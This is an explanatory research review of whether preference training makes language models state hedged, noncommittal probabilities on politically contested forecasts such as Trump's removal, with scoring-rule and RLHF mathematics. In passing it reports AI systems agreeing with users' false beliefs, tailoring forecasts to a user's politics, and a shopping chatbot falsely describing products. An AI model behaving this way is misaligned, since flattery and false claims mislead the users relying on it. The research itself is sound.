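# Does preference training push AI models toward noncommittal probabilities on politically contested questions?

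## What counts as a noncommittal probability?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate the probability of a future event, such as an election result, a court ruling or a vote in a legislature. Before releasing a model, developers tune it on judgements of which of two answers is better, a process called preference training. Many developers also want their models to stay politically neutral. Either the training or the aim of neutrality could push a model's forecasts toward 50% when one political side would welcome a confident forecast and the other would resent it. Researchers have done little to test this directly. Any test needs a way to distinguish evasive forecasts from those that are uncertain for good reason, because both can be the same number.

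One politically charged question, in the sense used here, is whether Congress will impeach President Donald Trump and remove him from office before his term ends. Events will settle it, and one side would welcome an answer that the other would resent. Mesa (2026), in *Nate Silver sees "reasonable" chances Donald Trump gets impeached, removed*, reported that on November 26, 2026 traders on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events, put the chance at 22%. A day earlier they had put the chance that the House of Representatives would impeach him, which takes only a simple majority, at 65%. Removal takes 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 3, so even a united party would need 11 Republicans. The Senate has never removed a president, and in February 2021 it fell ten votes short of convicting Trump. The election forecaster Nate Silver nevertheless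 called odds of about 25% "entirely reasonable", while his podcast co-host Clare Malone did not expect removal to happen.

A chatbot asked this question can avoid committing itself in four ways. It can refuse, saying that it does not speculate about politics. It can answer vaguely that removal "could" happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, says in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) that such words convey little because people take "could" or "might" to mean anything from about 10% to about 85%. The chatbot can also state a middle number, such as 50%. Or it can lean toward the user's side, giving 40% to someone who has sounded hostile to Trump and 5% to an admirer.

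These evasions need different tests. Anyone can count refusals, and readers can translate vague words into numbers. Leaning toward the user shows up only when people of different politics ask the same question, and averaging over users hides it. The 40% and the 5%, for example, average to 22.5%, almost exactly the market's price. The suspicion about preference training and politics is mainly about the middle number, which is the hardest to detect because it looks like a real forecast and is sometimes the right one.

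### Preference training in outline

Developers begin with a base model, which they have trained only to predict text. It can continue a news article plausibly, but it may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or an argument in a comment thread, since all of these follow questions on the internet. If it writes a probability, that number is a likely continuation of the preceding text. The written number is the model's stated probability, which is distinct from the internal probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.

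In preference training, the model writes two answers to one prompt, a person marks the better one, and the training procedure makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the human choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer and can score far more answers than people could read. Some developers use an AI model that follows written principles to do part of the judging. How far a slight preference among raters can move a stated number depends on the mathematics of the procedure. Raters normally judge a forecast soon after the model has written it, often long before the event, so they can reward it for sounding sensible but not yet for being accurate.

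Besides preference training, developers train a commercial assistant on example conversations, reward it for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, and give it standing instructions for each chat. Any of these could shift its probabilities, so a chatbot's hedging is weak evidence about preference training in particular. Comparing the same model just before and just after preference training would give better evidence.

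In this field, the term "base model" can be misleading. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that searches the news and forecasts real events. They call one of its components, GPT-4-1106-Preview, their "base model", although OpenAI had already tuned it as an assistant. The other component is GPT-4-0613, an older assistant model, which they trained further on forecasts that were more accurate than the human crowd's. Because both are assistant models, comparing them doesn't show how a model without preference training would behave.

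### Forecasts and questions of value

On the podcast that Mesa reported, Silver said Trump could lose office, and "should be" removed, if he was working to profit from sales of advanced chips to China. Silver offered no evidence of such profits. The first claim is a forecast, and by January 2029 we will know whether the Senate convicted Trump, but the second is a value judgement that no vote can prove right or wrong.

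People ask chatbots both kinds of question. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates before the November midterm elections. No outcome can settle which candidate deserves a vote. A model that sets out the case for each and declines to choose may be tactful or unhelpful, but nobody can show that it was miscalibrated. The measures below apply only to forecasts.

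A topic becomes a forecasting question when resolution terms, written in advance, fix what will count as a yes. One example in Halawi and colleagues' collection is whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1, 2023. The terms required it to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on April 30, and it did so on April 20. Political questions often lack such terms. "Will the tariffs hurt the economy?" becomes a forecasting question once somebody names a statistic, a threshold and a date. Until then, a model's failure to give a number is partly excusable.

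### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Good forecasts have two properties, calibration and resolution. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Resolution, which many statisticians call "discrimination", is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not.

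A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still noncommittal, giving forecasts that hardly distinguish one case from another. Tetlock ran into this when scoring political experts over many years, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score. For one question it is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; the score for a set of questions is the average. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Halawi and colleagues use it because it is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true chance. A line of algebra makes the reason plain. If the true chance is *p*, the expected score is

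*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it grows with the square of the distance from the true one. If the true probability is 90%, stating 70% adds a penalty of 0.04 on average, and stating 50% adds 0.16.

Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, each about whether an event will happen. The event has a true chance of 90% in half the questions and 10% in the other half, and the outcomes match those chances exactly, so 45 of the first 50 events happen and 5 of the second 50 do. The first forecaster knows the chances and states them. The second can tell the two groups apart just as well but says 70% instead of 90% and 30% instead of 10%. The third says 50% every time.

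The forecaster who states 90% and 10% scores 0.09. The one who states 70% and 30% scores 0.13, which is the average squared error when each group of fifty has 45 questions with an error of 0.09 and 5 with an error of 0.49. The one who always states 50% scores 0.25, but is perfectly calibrated on this set because exactly half of the 100 events happen.

Statisticians make the difference visible by splitting the Brier score into parts:

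Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability and resolution are computed by grouping the questions by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happen, so a high value is bad, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, here 0.5 × 0.5.

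| Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 70% and 30% has lost no resolution, because those forecasts still separate the more likely events from the less likely ones. Anyone who knows the pattern can read 70% as 90% and 30% as 10% and recover the better score. Muted forecasts like these and flattened forecasts, such as a constant 50%, are both noncommittal, but only the muted ones can be corrected from the numbers alone, because a constant 50% gives every event the same probability.

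A calibration check alone therefore cannot detect a noncommittal forecaster, and on this set it would rank the constant 50% above the far more useful 70% and 30%. The blogger accelxr writes in *Automated Oracle* that a model that gives 50% on everything has perfect calibration and no usefulness, but this holds only where about half the events happen. If a tenth of them happen, a constant 50% is badly miscalibrated, while a constant 10% is calibrated but uninformative. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) states more generally that a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency is calibrated and does not discriminate at all.

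Resin also shows how this can go wrong in practice, by re-examining a method for adjusting image classifiers' probabilities that earlier researchers had recommended because it gave the lowest calibration error. The method reduced miscalibration, measured class by class, by more than four-fifths. But average accuracy over seven classifiers dropped from 95.1% to 89.0% on one standard set of images and from 77.5% to 48.3% on a harder one, and the Brier score more than doubled on both, because the adjustment discarded much of the classifiers' predictive information. Labeling images is very different from forecasting elections, but the arithmetic is the same, so a developer who tuned a forecasting model for calibration error alone could also make its forecasts less informative.

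A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability, and calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2020) proposes a version of this diagram in which long horizontal stretches are a sign of weak discrimination, because the stated probability rises while the observed frequency stays the same.

### The calibration slope

Hedging, in the strict sense, is stating a probability closer to 50% than the model's evidence warrants. The calibration slope measures this. It is the factor by which one must multiply a forecaster's log-odds to match the outcomes. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance for an event divided by the chance against it, so 50% is zero and certainty is infinitely far from zero in either direction.

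For the forecaster who said 70% and 30%, a 70% forecast has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The events in that group happen 90% of the time, which gives log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. Dividing 2.20 by 0.85 gives a slope of about 2.6. The 30% forecasts give the same slope because both log-odds only change sign. The target slope is 1, which is the slope for the forecaster who said 90% and 10%.

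Medical statisticians use the same measure for models that predict disease. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, interpret a slope above 1 as a sign that risk estimates are too moderate and a slope below 1 as a sign that they are too extreme. One model they discuss, for coronary artery disease, had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on new patients in Innsbruck. Unlike a hedging model, it gave high estimates that were too high and low estimates that were too low.

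The slope can be calculated only if the forecasts vary, so it is undefined for a constant forecast of 50%, whose log-odds stay at zero under any multiplier. It also summarises a whole set of forecasts, so it cannot show that a single one is too moderate. If a model gives Trump's removal a 50% chance and the Senate acquits, the true chance could have been 50%, 22% or 2%. "Too moderate" can also mean either too close to 50% or too close to the overall frequency of the event. Van Calster and colleagues use the second meaning, with disease as the event. The two meanings coincide in the worked example, where the overall frequency is 50%, but they differ widely for uncommon events.

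The amount of data is a further constraint. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, and they consider it defensible to rely on the slope and intercept when there are fewer. The intercept compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of the event, and a negative value means the forecasts are generally too high. Few politically charged questions are likely to have resolved since a given model's training ended, so the slope and intercept may often be all anyone can estimate for them.

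### When a middle number is right

If two candidates are level in good polls on the eve of an election, a well-informed forecaster who says 50% is committing to the claim that neither side has an edge. A forecaster who knows nothing about either candidate may also say 50%, because they have no reason to favour one over the other. The uninformed forecaster should revise that number a lot after seeing a first solid poll, while the informed forecaster should revise it much less after seeing another one.

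Ignorance justifies a 50% forecast less often than people suppose, because a forecaster who lacks details about a case usually knows something about similar cases. For example, someone who had not followed the news since the midterms would still know that removing a president through impeachment takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate and has never happened. That is enough to rule out 50% as a starting point for the probability of removal.

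Unclear resolution terms can also move an honest forecast toward 50%. The markets in Mesa's report had different terms. Kalshi's covered removal before Trump's term ends, while Polymarket's, priced at 19 to 20%, covered removal before 2028. Suppose a user asks only whether Trump will "be forced out", without saying whether a resignation between the House vote and the Senate verdict counts. A forecaster who thinks the answer is 80% likely on one reading and 20% on the other, and who cannot tell which the user means, is right to say 50%, though giving both numbers would be more helpful.

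People also have a bad habit of saying "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, as Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) concluded about some survey respondents in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*. When surveys asked for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, an unexpected number of people answered 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin traced this cluster to the open-ended response scale, since it vanished when respondents chose from explicit options. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) likewise treats such a "50" as a verbal phrase that the speaker does not intend as 50%, so a number can be as vague as "might". Numbers still work better than words on the whole. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that numerical formats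 separated low from high probabilities better than words did and were less prone to the fifty-fifty effect.

People often write "fifty-fifty" to mean "who knows", and a language model could learn that usage from human text before any preference training begins. This is conjecture, but it means that a surplus of 50s in a chatbot's forecasts could have a cause other than preference training.

High stakes can also push people toward 50%. Tetlock describes a meeting where advisers gave President Obama their estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. The estimates ran from about 35% to 95%, with a median of about 75%, and Obama remarked that it seemed like a coin flip. Tetlock suggests that if friends had given Obama the same spread of odds on a basketball game, he would have called it three to one. The basketball comparison is a thought experiment,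 so it illustrates a hypothesis about what people consider proper to say in matters of national security but does not test it.

Disagreement among sources does not justify a middle estimate either. If each adviser had said 75% based on separate evidence, one using satellite pictures and another using intercepted calls, the combined estimate should have been higher than 75%, because the pieces of evidence add up. Simple averaging ignores this and leaves the answer too close to 50%. Several AI forecasting systems, including the one that Halawi and colleagues built, average separate forecasts, which could introduce some underconfidence regardless of what the raters preferred.

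### Rare events

Hedging overstates the risk of an unlikely event, though it resembles caution near the middle of the scale. If an event has a true chance of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, a forecaster who halves the log-odds gets odds of 1 to 7, or 12.5%. That is more than six times the true chance, and a forecaster who answers 50% gives 25 times the true chance.

This kind of exaggeration matters when people act on the numbers. Van Calster and colleagues compare two tools that British doctors could use to estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease. The tools ranked patients almost equally well, but one overestimated the risk. If doctors treated men with an estimated risk of 20% or more, the calibrated tool would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other would select 206.

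Overstating a political risk also favours one side. If the market's 22% for Trump's removal is roughly right, a chatbot that says 50% is giving more than twice the true probability of an outcome that the president's opponents hope for and his supporters dread. If Malone is right that the market is too high, the distortion is even larger. To a reader who knows the Senate arithmetic, 50% looks like wishful thinking by Democrats, even though a developer might see it as neutral. For a near-certain event, an answer of 50% understates the chance and so favours whoever hopes the event won't happen.

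A model may give a middling probability to an unlikely event for reasons other than caution. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a test in which a model selected open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chances of resolving each one. Its estimates averaged 62% over 87 problems, but it resolved only 9, about 10%. The model was grossly overconfident, but because its estimates lay near the middle of the scale, a reader who did not know what kind of event they were for could easily have mistaken them for modesty. The estimates still carried information, since a problem the model went on to resolve had a 71% chance of having a higher estimate than one it did not.

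The Brier score barely penalizes such errors when events are rare. If an event's true chance is 2%, forecasting 12.5% adds 0.011 to the expected score, about a quarter of what forecasting 70% adds when the true chance is 90%. The slope can't be computed if a set contains only long shots and the forecaster gives each one 12.5%, because the forecasts don't vary. The error can still be measured by the intercept, here about −1.9, or by comparing the number of events the forecasts imply with the number that happened. A forecaster who gives 12.5% on each of 200 such questions expects 25 events, and about 4 occur.

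## How could preference training change the probability a model states?

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on a system that combines several forecasts from language models, describes an "annoying bias" that makes models hedge toward 50% and names RLHF as the likely source. That explanation is a conjecture. Mathematically, preference training can push a model toward 50% or make it more confident than its evidence warrants, depending mostly on what raters like.

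### From comparisons to rewards

Suppose a user asks how likely party X is to win an election, and a rater marks the better of two answers. The mark records the rater's choice, but not how strongly they felt or why. To turn such choices into rewards, the scores that a reward model gives, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which treats a comparison like a match between two players of different strength. If answer A has reward *r*(A) and answer B has reward *r*(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

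P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If two answers have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. The developer fits the reward model by choosing the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. With only two answers and plenty of comparisons, the fitted gap is the log-odds of winning a comparison, so an answer that wins 73% of the time ends up one point ahead. That gap reflects how often raters prefer the answer, which is separate from the party's chance of winning the election.

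This procedure does not use the election result. Raters who follow the polls may favour a probability consistent with the polling, so accuracy can indirectly raise an answer's rating. But a rater who finds 80% presumptuous will mark it down whether or not party X wins.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed that early judgements can mislead. They trained shopping chatbots on immediate feedback from simulated customers, played by a larger language model. During training, the customers' satisfaction rose while their real benefit, which depended on whether the purchase met their needs and at what price, fell below zero. When the simulated customers saw how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback, both satisfaction and benefit rose. Immediate feedback did not make the chatbots cautious, and one falsely described two products as having 8K resolution. Early judgement can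 let raters' tastes dominate their feedback, but it does not determine what those tastes are.

If raters never compare two forecasts about Congress, which may happen, the reward model has to extrapolate from other comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research that treats preference training as a kind of election among answers. They point out that the same function scores answers to every question, so the score of each answer is tied to the scores of the others. In some mathematical examples, this makes the reward model rank two answers in the wrong order even though every rater agrees on which is better. Similarly, if raters prefer cautious answers to medical questions, the reward model could also come to favor cautious election forecasts, but this is speculation.

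### From rewards to a changed model

The developer then trains the model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the same model just before preference training. The reference model is usually not a base model, since developers have typically trained it on example conversations first. If π(*y*) is the probability that the new model gives answer *y*, and π_ref(*y*) the probability that the reference model gives it, the aim is to maximise

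average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. It is the average of ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over the new model's answers, and it is zero only if the two models match. β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β lets training change the model more.

The best solution has a simple form. Define

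π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the aim turns it into

β ln *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on the new model, and the second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π\*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the solution this way. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes τ for β, while Halpern and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same ideal solution.

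For any two answers, the formula amounts to

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap/β).

Because training multiplies the old odds, it can only make existing answers more or less common. Under this formula, a reference model that never writes "65%" will not learn to write it, however much raters would like it. In practice, a model can try only a narrow range of numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in standard reinforcement learning sampled few distinct confidence values for each question, and that training on examples beforehand doubled the number of distinct values.

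### Two camps of raters

Suppose a reference model gives party X an 80% chance of winning in four out of five answers and a 50% chance in the rest. All raters value the 50% answer at zero. Half of them support party X and value the 80% answer at +0.5, while the other half oppose the party and value that answer at −1.5. These numbers are invented to reflect the suspicion that people resent an unwelcome forecast more than they enjoy a welcome one.

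If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, supporters pick the 80% answer 62% of the time and opponents 18%. Overall, raters pick it in about 40% of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of about −0.40. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the odds of the 80% answer by e^(−0.40/0.25), or about 0.21. This lowers the odds from 4:1 to about 0.82:1, and the answer's share from 80% to about 45%.

The average stated probability drops from 74% to about 64%. If the true chance is 80%, the expected Brier penalty for stating the wrong number rises from 0.018 to 0.049. The drop can happen even if no rater thinks 50% is the more accurate forecast.

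If all raters value the 80% answer at +0.5, its share rises to about 97% instead. The table shows results for these and other groups of raters, and for a stronger setting of β.

| How raters value the 80% answer | Comparisons it wins | Its share after training, β = 0.25 | Its share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half +0.5, half −1.5 | 40% | 45% | 7% |
| All +0.5 | 62% | 97% | 99.8% |
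| Half +1, half −1 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% at +1, 60% at −1 | 45% | 66% | 39% |
| 70% at +1, 30% at −1 | 59% | 95% | 99.4% |

When the two political camps are equal in size and feel equally strongly, their choices cancel out and training doesn't change how the model answers. Hedging therefore requires something besides political division. It could be stronger resentment on one side, as in the first row, or a group of raters who dislike bold political forecasts in general. The fourth row fits a pool with 40% supporters, 40% opponents and 20% who prefer neutrality.

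A lopsided pool tilts the model's forecasts toward the party most raters support. In the last row, where 70% of raters support party X, the model becomes more confident that X will win. If party Y were the favourite and the same raters judged an 80% forecast for Y, that forecast's share would fall to about 47% with β at 0.25. The model would hedge only when Y was ahead, so anyone who tested it only on those races would mistake a partisan lean for general caution.

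Halpern and colleagues describe a more general reason to expect compromise. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. The score is named after an 18th-century voting rule that tends to favour answers most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Critics have long complained that this rewards blandness.

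Preference training favours a 50% forecast only if some raters prefer it to the alternatives. Suppose raters compare pairs of forecasts for party X, chosen from 80%, 50% and 20%. If half the raters rank them in that order and half in reverse, each forecast wins half its comparisons, so the 50% forecast has no advantage. If instead a third of the raters favour each order and the remaining third prefer 50% and have no preference between the other two, the 50% forecast wins two-thirds of its comparisons and the others win about 42% each.

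If each rater makes only one comparison, developers cannot tell whether a 50–50 split means that nobody cares or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater would be enough to distinguish these cases, under some assumptions about how people choose. Many developers also discard the size of the split by replacing each rater's verdict with the majority's before fitting the reward model. In the two-camp example, that would turn a 60–40 preference for the 50% answer into a unanimous one.

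Actual preferences might differ from all of these. For example, *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found 1.48 times as many hedging expressions in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones, in a set of answers about images that an AI judge had rated. But a judge that prefers phrases like "appears to be" won't necessarily prefer a stated probability of 50%.

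### Numbers that raters never considered

Raters judge whole answers, so a stated probability can become more common because of the text around it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that gives the size of this effect. In the notation used here, the change in how often a trait appears equals the covariance, across the reference model's answers, between the trait and e^(*r*/β), divided by the average of e^(*r*/β). A trait therefore becomes more common if it tends to occur in answers with high rewards. The paper applies the theorem to sycophancy, which it treats as agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem holds for any trait, including a stated probability of 50%. If raters like answers that set out both parties' prospects, and such answers usually end in "50%", training will make "50%" more common even if no rater cared about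 the number.

The theorem also implies that training has little effect where the reference model almost always gives the same answer. If the reference model gave the 80% answer 999 times in 1,000, the two camps above would reduce that answer's share only to about 99.5%, with β at 0.25. Hedging that comes from preference training should therefore be worst on questions where the reference model already gave mixed answers. Researchers can identify these questions by asking the reference model each one many times.

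Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They used public reward models to score responses that agreed with the user and responses that corrected them, and sorted the questions by which kind scored higher on average. Then they had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. The more responses they chose from, the more often the chosen one agreed with the user on questions where agreement scored higher, and the less often it did on the others. This is good evidence that selection by reward shifts behaviour toward the kind of response that scores higher. But the theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the exact percentages in the two-camp example are best treated as illustrative.

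### Why the majority's taste wins by so much

The table's last column uses β = 0.1 because developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They show what this does to disagreement. If a share *p* of raters prefers one of two answers, the ideal trained model gives that answer with a probability proportional to

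π_ref(*y*) × *p*^(1/β).

With β at 0.1, the formula raises the raters' shares to the tenth power. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, 20% prefer the other, and the reference model gave both equally often, the 4-to-1 odds among raters become about a million to 1 in the trained model. A modest majority for either "50%" or "80%" could therefore make the model almost never state the other.

Slocum and colleagues trace this to the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once. It keeps the model close to the reference model, and it keeps the answers varied. A developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from raters also weakens the pressure for variety. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight. β still governs closeness to the reference model, while a new weight, α, governs variety, and the ideal probability becomes proportional to

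π_ref(*y*)^(β/α) × *p*^(1/α).

Standard training is the special case where α equals β. When α is 1, the raters' shares are not raised to a higher power, so the trained model reflects minority preferences in proportion to their support, adjusted for what the reference model already favoured.

In the two-camp example, with β at 0.25 and α at 1, the 80% answer gets a share of about 49%, compared with 45% under standard training. If all raters value it at +0.5, its share is about 70% instead of 97%. The remedy makes the shares less extreme, but it still trains the model to match raters' preferences. Slocum and colleagues call the result well calibrated in the sense that the model's answers match the distribution of those preferences. That's the wrong target for a forecast, because the share of raters who like "80%" is little evidence of whether party X will win.

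Their experiments support the narrower claim about variety. They tuned versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and found that Soft Preference Learning produced more varied answers for a given loss of quality than the usual method, which adds randomness as the model writes. It also widened the range of stances on the 60 statements of the Political Compass, an online political quiz. The best results came from settings between standard training and full proportionality. Amplifying the majority somewhat may even be useful, since raters disagreed 37% of the time in one training set, and much of that disagreement was probably noise.

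### Varied answers and extreme numbers

Slocum and colleagues also found that standard preference training made the model overconfident on multiple-choice tests. This is compatible with the idea that preference training causes hedging, because the researchers measured the internal probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, not probabilities it stated in its answers. A model can concentrate its internal probability just as heavily on a cautious forecast, for example by giving a 99.9% probability to writing "50%".

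Preference training directly changes how often a model gives each answer. Whether the stated numbers move toward the middle or the extremes depends on which answer becomes most common. In the two-camp example with β at 0.1, the trained model writes "50%" about 93% of the time, so its forecasts are both less varied and more hedged.

If a researcher asks a model who will win and treats the share of answers naming party X as the forecast, narrowing the range of answers makes the forecast more extreme by definition. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) uses this kind of measure, adding up the model's internal probabilities for every complete response that names a given outcome. It finds that training can distort accurate probabilities measured this way, but a probability that the model writes out could behave differently.

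The variation between a model's runs is a poor guide to how extreme or accurate its probabilities are. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. A typical trial's forecast varied by about two percentage points between runs for every model tested, including Claude and DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of trials, and on about a fifth of those in the repeated test it switched from one extreme to the other. Its Brier score was 0.223 before any correction, worse than always stating the overall completion rate, while Claude's was much better than that benchmark.

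In some models, imitation of example answers narrows output more than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. In the model built for step-by-step reasoning, imitation removed 62% of the base model's variety, and preference training with DPO removed another 4 points. In the general assistant, imitation removed 38% and DPO another 23 points. The reasoning model had learned from the outputs of just two other models, which probably explains its larger early loss. None of the tasks was forecasting, so the split could differ there.

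### Other causes of a middle number

At least five other things could make a chatbot answer "50%". Each predicts something that helps to tell it apart from the others.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Preference training | Middle numbers become more common between the versions just before and just after this stage, and the effect reverses if raters with opposite tastes judge the same answers |
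| Imitation of cautious text | Middle numbers are already common before preference training, and their frequency changes with the texts or example conversations the model learned from |
| Refusal training | The model mostly declines to answer, and gives middle numbers only when a user insists on a number |
| Written principles | Hedging is concentrated on topics the principles cover, and changes when the developer rewrites them and retrains |
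| System prompt | Hedging disappears when the developer removes the standing instructions, without any retraining |
| Lack of information | Forecasts move away from the middle when the model gets relevant evidence, and pushing them outward without new evidence makes them less accurate |

Imitation is a serious alternative explanation for noncommittal probabilities because cautious language is common before preference training begins. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that base models and models trained only to follow instructions used more weakening expressions than strengthening ones, whereas models trained with RLHF did the reverse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) shows how to separate the effects of imitation from those of other methods by training one small model on the same data in three ways. Imitating the correct answers kept the model's confidence well calibrated, while DPO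 and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The DPO comparisons paired correct answers with wrong or empty ones, so they did not reflect raters' preferences. A similar experiment with election forecasts would need comparisons made by real raters.

Refusal training normally teaches a model when to withhold an answer, rather than to state a noncommittal probability. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for "I don't know". If that amount is 0.5, abstaining scores higher on average than answering whenever the model's chance of being right is below 75%. The scheme doesn't reward answering "50%", though a model that has learned to abstain might give that number when a user forbids refusals.

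The effect of written principles is harder to separate from that of preference training, because developers often use preference training to apply them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility". If they were right, the instructions caused some of the hedging through preference training, and the same raters with different instructions might have produced a blunter model.

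The InstructGPT paper also illustrates the test for system prompts. With an instruction to be respectful, the assistant produced less toxic text than its predecessor GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. Outsiders often can't run this test on a commercial chatbot because they can't remove the company's standing instructions, but they may be able to run it on the same model through a developer interface, or on an open model.

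A model may state a noncommittal probability because it lacks information, not because preference training taught it to hedge. Checking whether more extreme forecasts would have been more accurate can help distinguish the two. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged several model forecasts for each question and multiplied the log-odds of each average by √3 (about 1.73), which moves it away from 50%. Earlier work had used this correction against hedging. Here it made the Brier score, where lower is better, slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts were evidently not hedged enough for a correction of this size to help, though a smaller one might have.

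The second kind of evidence comes from the model's internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) investigates whether a simple statistical readout of this activity can recover information that the model's stated confidence misses. If such a readout could distinguish events that happen from events that do not, while the model wrote "50%" for all of them, lack of information could not fully explain the model's answers. Researchers would still have to apply the readout to the same model before and after each stage of training to find out whether preference training, imitation or an instruction had kept the information out of those answers.

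## Do raters and reward models favour hedging or confidence?

Preference training makes middle forecasts more common only if answers containing them earn higher rewards. Most studies of factual questions suggest that confident answers earn more. Reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and models express more confidence after preference training than before. Results for other kinds of question are mixed. Some reward models favour vague answers, some AI judges favour hedged ones, and Americans of both parties prefer political answers that sound balanced. None of these studies asked raters to choose between two probabilities for the same future event, so applying the results to forecasts involves some guesswork.

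### Words of doubt on factual questions

*Relying on the Unreliable* tested a public reward model on questions about the capitals of countries. Each reply was an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for those with a strengthening expression, such as "I'm 100% certain", and −1.86 for those with a weakening one, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened openings means that the plain one should win about 99.7% of comparisons.

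Human raters were far less one-sided than the reward model. The researchers examined the four collections of comparisons behind that model and counted expressions that weaken or strengthen a claim in the chosen and rejected texts. Weakening expressions appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and strengthening expressions in 2.72% and 2.95%. When a weakened text competed with a plain one, raters chose the weakened text 9% less often. These raters mildly disliked hedging and showed no preference for expressions of certainty. The reward model seems to have turned that mild dislike into near-total rejection, although the comparison is rough because whole texts differ in many ways besides their hedges.

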